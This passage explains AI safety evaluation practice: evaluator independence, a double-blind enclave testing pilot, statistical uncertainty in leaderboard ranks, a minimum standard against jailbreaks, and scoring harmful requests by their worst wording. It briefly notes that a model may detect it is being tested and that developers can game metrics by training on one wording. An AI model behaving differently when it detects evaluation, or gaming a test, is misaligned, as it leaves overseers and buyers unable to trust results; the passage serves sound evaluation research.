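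Private questions also become less useful over time, since developers may log them during a test. Truong and colleagues recommend rotating the questions, writing new ones and limiting how often each is used. This is a continuing expense. The new questions must also match the old ones in difficulty, or scores from different years won't be comparable.

Independence matters more when an evaluator discloses less. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, covers outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says that leading AI companies shouldn't own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Some publishers of safety rankings might not meet the condition on other business, because they sell services to the developers they rank.

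Rules like these leave gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, for overlooking evaluators' recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers from them. It also argues that the standard can't stop a company from using future access as leverage over evaluators. Buyers can't tell from a score whether the evaluator was under that pressure.

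### Double-blind testing

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot meant to keep both an evaluator's questions and a developer's model private. Its partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the nonprofit OpenMined, the evaluation institute AVERI and MLCommons. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pilot worked.

The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer whose chips encrypt the data in memory. The company that runs the computer shouldn't be able to read that data. The enclave can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which lets outsiders check that nobody has swapped the program. A test has seven steps:

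1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, the evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code, and the two agree to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special access.
3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model or test to practice on.
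5. Both upload their real code and private material. They can black out the parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, software checks that they use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

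AVERI used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's institute then ran its own private prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but that trial used a public model and public questions, so neither side had a secret at risk.

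The pilot didn't fully achieve the design. Google's model relied on proprietary code that the team couldn't replace with open-source parts in time, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint.

An enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chipmaker don't work together against them. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test. Isaac and colleagues write that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. More accurately, Google would have had to subvert its own system to see them, and there is no sign that it did. An evaluator would need to trust the developer less if another company ran the cloud service and all the code were open to inspection.

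Trask and colleagues say that encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. The larger burden is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The largest models need many chips working together, which the team has not yet tried.

The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot shows that double-blind testing is possible but not whether it changes results. Double-blind testing would be especially useful where a developer insists on keeping the questions. But none of the seven steps checks that the model in the enclave is the one on sale, and a model may still detect that it is being tested.

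### Why a private test can be less accurate

A private test can mislead buyers even if no question leaks. Dave and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of an AI market over 40 monthly rounds. Six developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, while 51 groups of consumers choose among their models. An evaluator, news media, a regulator and four kinds of funder also take part. Language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in one version, and fixed rules make them in another.

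For each of 13 invented benchmarks, the researchers compared a model's published score with how well the model served the consumers whose needs best matched what the benchmark tested. When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on 10 and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all 10 runs with language models. In the version with fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine of the 13 benchmarks.

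The gap widened because the simulation's private questions reward a slightly different mix of skills from the public ones. The clinical benchmark puts most of its weight on knowledge, but the simulated developers are better at reasoning than at knowledge because the full set of benchmarks rewards reasoning more. The private clinical test shifts some credit from knowledge to reasoning, which raises scores even though the models don't serve their users any better.

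A simplified example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model scores 80 on reasoning and 50 on knowledge, and consumers' satisfaction with it is 58:

| | Weight on knowledge | Weight on reasoning | Score | Gap from satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | 0.65 | 0.35 | 60.5 | 2.5 |
| Private test | 0.50 | 0.50 | 65.0 | 7.0 |

If the model had been better at knowledge than at reasoning, the same change would have lowered its score. The consistent pattern disappeared when the researchers kept the same weights and changed only how the evaluator reported results.

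The researchers built the difference in weights into the simulation and didn't test whether any real benchmark has it. They also chose the consumers' needs, and when they counted only consumers who care most about safety, four of the 13 results reversed. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses and say it doesn't predict any real market. The simulation also leaves out companies that run their own trials before buying.

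Still, a publisher can easily check the hypothesis by giving the public and private questions to models that have trained on neither and seeing whether the two sets rank the models alike. The publisher of a safety leaderboard should be particularly careful that the private set doesn't contain, say, more plainly worded requests and fewer disguised ones than its public description suggests.

### Reporting how uncertain a rank is

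Hiding the questions does nothing about luck. Suppose two models each answer the same 400 harmful prompts. Model A fails on 8 and model B on 12, so their attack success rates are 2% and 3%. Treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 400) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points, slightly more than the difference itself. A 95% margin of error runs from model A being worse by 1.2 points to its being better by 3.2, so the test hasn't settled which model is safer.

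Because both models answered the same prompts, their results may not be independent. In the case most favorable to model A, its 8 failures are all among model B's 12, and the models differ on only four prompts. If either model had been equally likely to be the one that failed each of those four, the same model would fail all four an eighth of the time, which is still too often to be confident in the ranking. If the results were independent, it would take roughly 1,900 prompts for a 1-point difference to exceed its margin of error.

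Luck also tends to inflate the top score on a long list. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this effect on 14 capability benchmarks.

The researchers repeatedly draw a random sample of a benchmark's tasks and rank the models again on each sample. The model that leads a sample usually scores higher on it than on the full benchmark. The average difference, adjusted for the smaller sample size, estimates how much luck inflates the top score. Each model's range of ranks across the samples shows how secure its place is. The researchers put models in the same tier if their ranges share at least one rank.

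| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Top score after correction | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

The SWE-bench results are from early 2026, and newer models have since scored much higher, but the results still show that some claims to first place meant little. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9 points that the researchers attribute to luck.

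Xu and colleagues tested the correction by repeatedly splitting each benchmark in half, picking the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. On average, the winner's first-half score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The correction doesn't account for mistakes by AI judges, contamination or variation in a model's answers to the same prompt, so the real uncertainty is larger.

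The study included no safety benchmarks, but the same statistical problem arises when models are ranked by lowest attack success rate. Keeping the questions private doesn't solve it. Using more questions reduces the inflation, but halving it takes about four times as many.

Publishing tiers takes almost no extra work once an evaluator has the results for each question. Publishers may resist because a 13-way tie makes a poor headline and a developer can't advertise it as first place. But the tie is useful to buyers because it shows which models they can compare on price and other qualities without giving up any safety that the test can detect.

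### Publishing every version, or setting a minimum

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to permanently publish the score of every version it tests. If an evaluator did this, readers could see, for example, that a score of 96 was the best of ten attempts, most of them around 92, and discount it. Publishing every score would also expose some of a developer's experiments to its rivals.

The rule works best when the evaluator keeps the questions secret and records every attempt. With a public benchmark, the rule would not cover versions that a developer tested privately.

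Another option is to set a minimum standard instead of ranking the models that meet it. FAR.AI set one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, alongside its leaderboard. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, version 1.0 lists popular jailbreak techniques, and ways to combine them, that a leading model should withstand. FAR.AI based the standard entirely on defenses that other developers already use, so a company that falls short can't easily argue that it is impossible to meet.

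FAR.AI reasons that an attacker refused by one model will try another, so security depends on the weakest of the capable models. A ranking encourages the leading developers to get further ahead, which does little to stop such an attacker, while a minimum standard pushes the developers at the bottom to improve. A minimum standard also suits FAR.AI's tests, which separated strong models from weak ones but couldn't rank the strongest.

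FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts. It also warns that passing doesn't mean a model is secure. Like any threshold, the standard gives developers little reason to go beyond it. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks and plans to raise the standard over time, which should help. A buyer would also need a test of how often the model refuses harmless requests.

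Other experts would have to accept FAR.AI's minimum standard before it could serve as a common requirement. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them across models or decide how much stronger they should get as models become more capable. Until there is an agreed way, a government that wrote FAR.AI's minimum into its contracts would be relying on one nonprofit's judgment.

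### Scoring the worst wording

Some metrics are easier to manipulate than others, even when everyone knows the rules. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this for online platforms, which regulators in Britain and the European Union increasingly judge by how much harmful content they show. Suppose an automatic detector scores each post from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and a platform passes if the average score of the posts it shows is at most 0.20. If the detector scores one wording of a hateful message 0.85 and another 0.10, the platform can pass by showing the second, although users see the same hateful message.

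Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group posts that mean the same thing and give every post in a group the group's highest score. Changing the wording then gains the platform nothing. If every harmful group has a score of at least 0.85, the metric also puts a limit on harm:

harmful share × 0.85 ≤ average score ≤ 0.20

The harmful share can therefore be at most 0.20 / 0.85, or about 24%. Without the grouping, the only safe assumption is that harmful posts score 0.10, which gives a limit of 200% and rules out nothing. The researchers prove that this correction is the mildest one that treats every wording in a group alike and never lowers a score.

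The result doesn't transfer directly to AI models, because a platform chooses which posts to show, whereas an evaluator chooses which prompts to send. But an evaluator could apply the same idea by writing each harmful request in several ways and counting the request as a failure if any wording gets a harmful answer. If a model gets 100 requests in five wordings each and gives harmful answers to 10 of the 500 prompts, it fails on 2% of prompts. The share of requests counted as failures is 10% if those answers involve ten different requests, but 2% if they involve only two. Under this scoring method, a developer would gain much less from training its model on only one wording of each request.

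This method takes five times as many prompts, and someone has to decide which wordings mean the same thing. Burnat and Davidson warn that a series of small edits can change a sentence's meaning. Their guarantee also covers only the kinds of rewording that the auditor has listed, and they tested it on artificial data, not on a working platform. Attackers invent wordings that nobody has listed, so this method would complement live attacks on a model rather than replace them.

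### A buyer's own tests

Developers have little reason to prepare for a buyer's own test, an advantage that public rankings lack. Doing well on a regional bank's 50 questions doesn't raise a model's public rank, and the developer probably doesn't know which of the bank's messages are tests. This advantage is weaker for a government that publishes its criteria and buys for hundreds of agencies.

The public ranking still helps narrow the choice. A buyer could rule out models that do badly on a test of deliberate misuse, treat those in the top tier as equal, and test two or three of them on its own work. A pharmacy chain choosing a customer chatbot, for example, could write questions a worried parent might ask about an overdose, which the model should answer, and requests from someone who wants to poison a relative, which it should refuse. The chain should test the whole product with its own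 instructions and filters in place, since those can change the results as much as the choice of model.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) describes a NIST pilot in which five organizations submitted seven AI applications for testing in three scenarios, one of them a meal planner. The evaluation's three levels were model testing, red teaming and field testing. NIST defines model testing as confirming an application's claimed capabilities, and field testing as studying its effects under normal use in fairly realistic conditions. A company could use the pilot as a template on a smaller scale by checking the vendor's main claims, having a few employees try to misuse the product, and letting a small group use it for ordinary work for a few weeks.

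Small buyers can learn a lot from a short test, though it can't prove that a model is safe. If a model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, 50 varied prompts will almost certainly reveal it. If the rate is 5%, the same number of prompts will produce at least one failure about 92% of the time. But a model that passes all 50 could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%, and buyers would need about 300 prompts without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. Businesses with similar needs, such as independent pharmacies, could share the cost of a larger test through a trade association if they kept the questions private.

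A buyer with no time to test models can still question the vendor. The international network of government AI institutes completed its first guide to good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says evaluators should give enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. For a safety score, a buyer could ask who ran the test, whether the tested model and filters are the ones on sale, how many versions the developer tried, how many attempts were made with each prompt, and how often the model refused harmless requests.

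The buyer should also ask whether the vendor will announce changes to the model. A score describes the version tested, and an update can change how the model behaves without changing its name. Rerunning the 50 prompts after each update would take an employee an afternoon.
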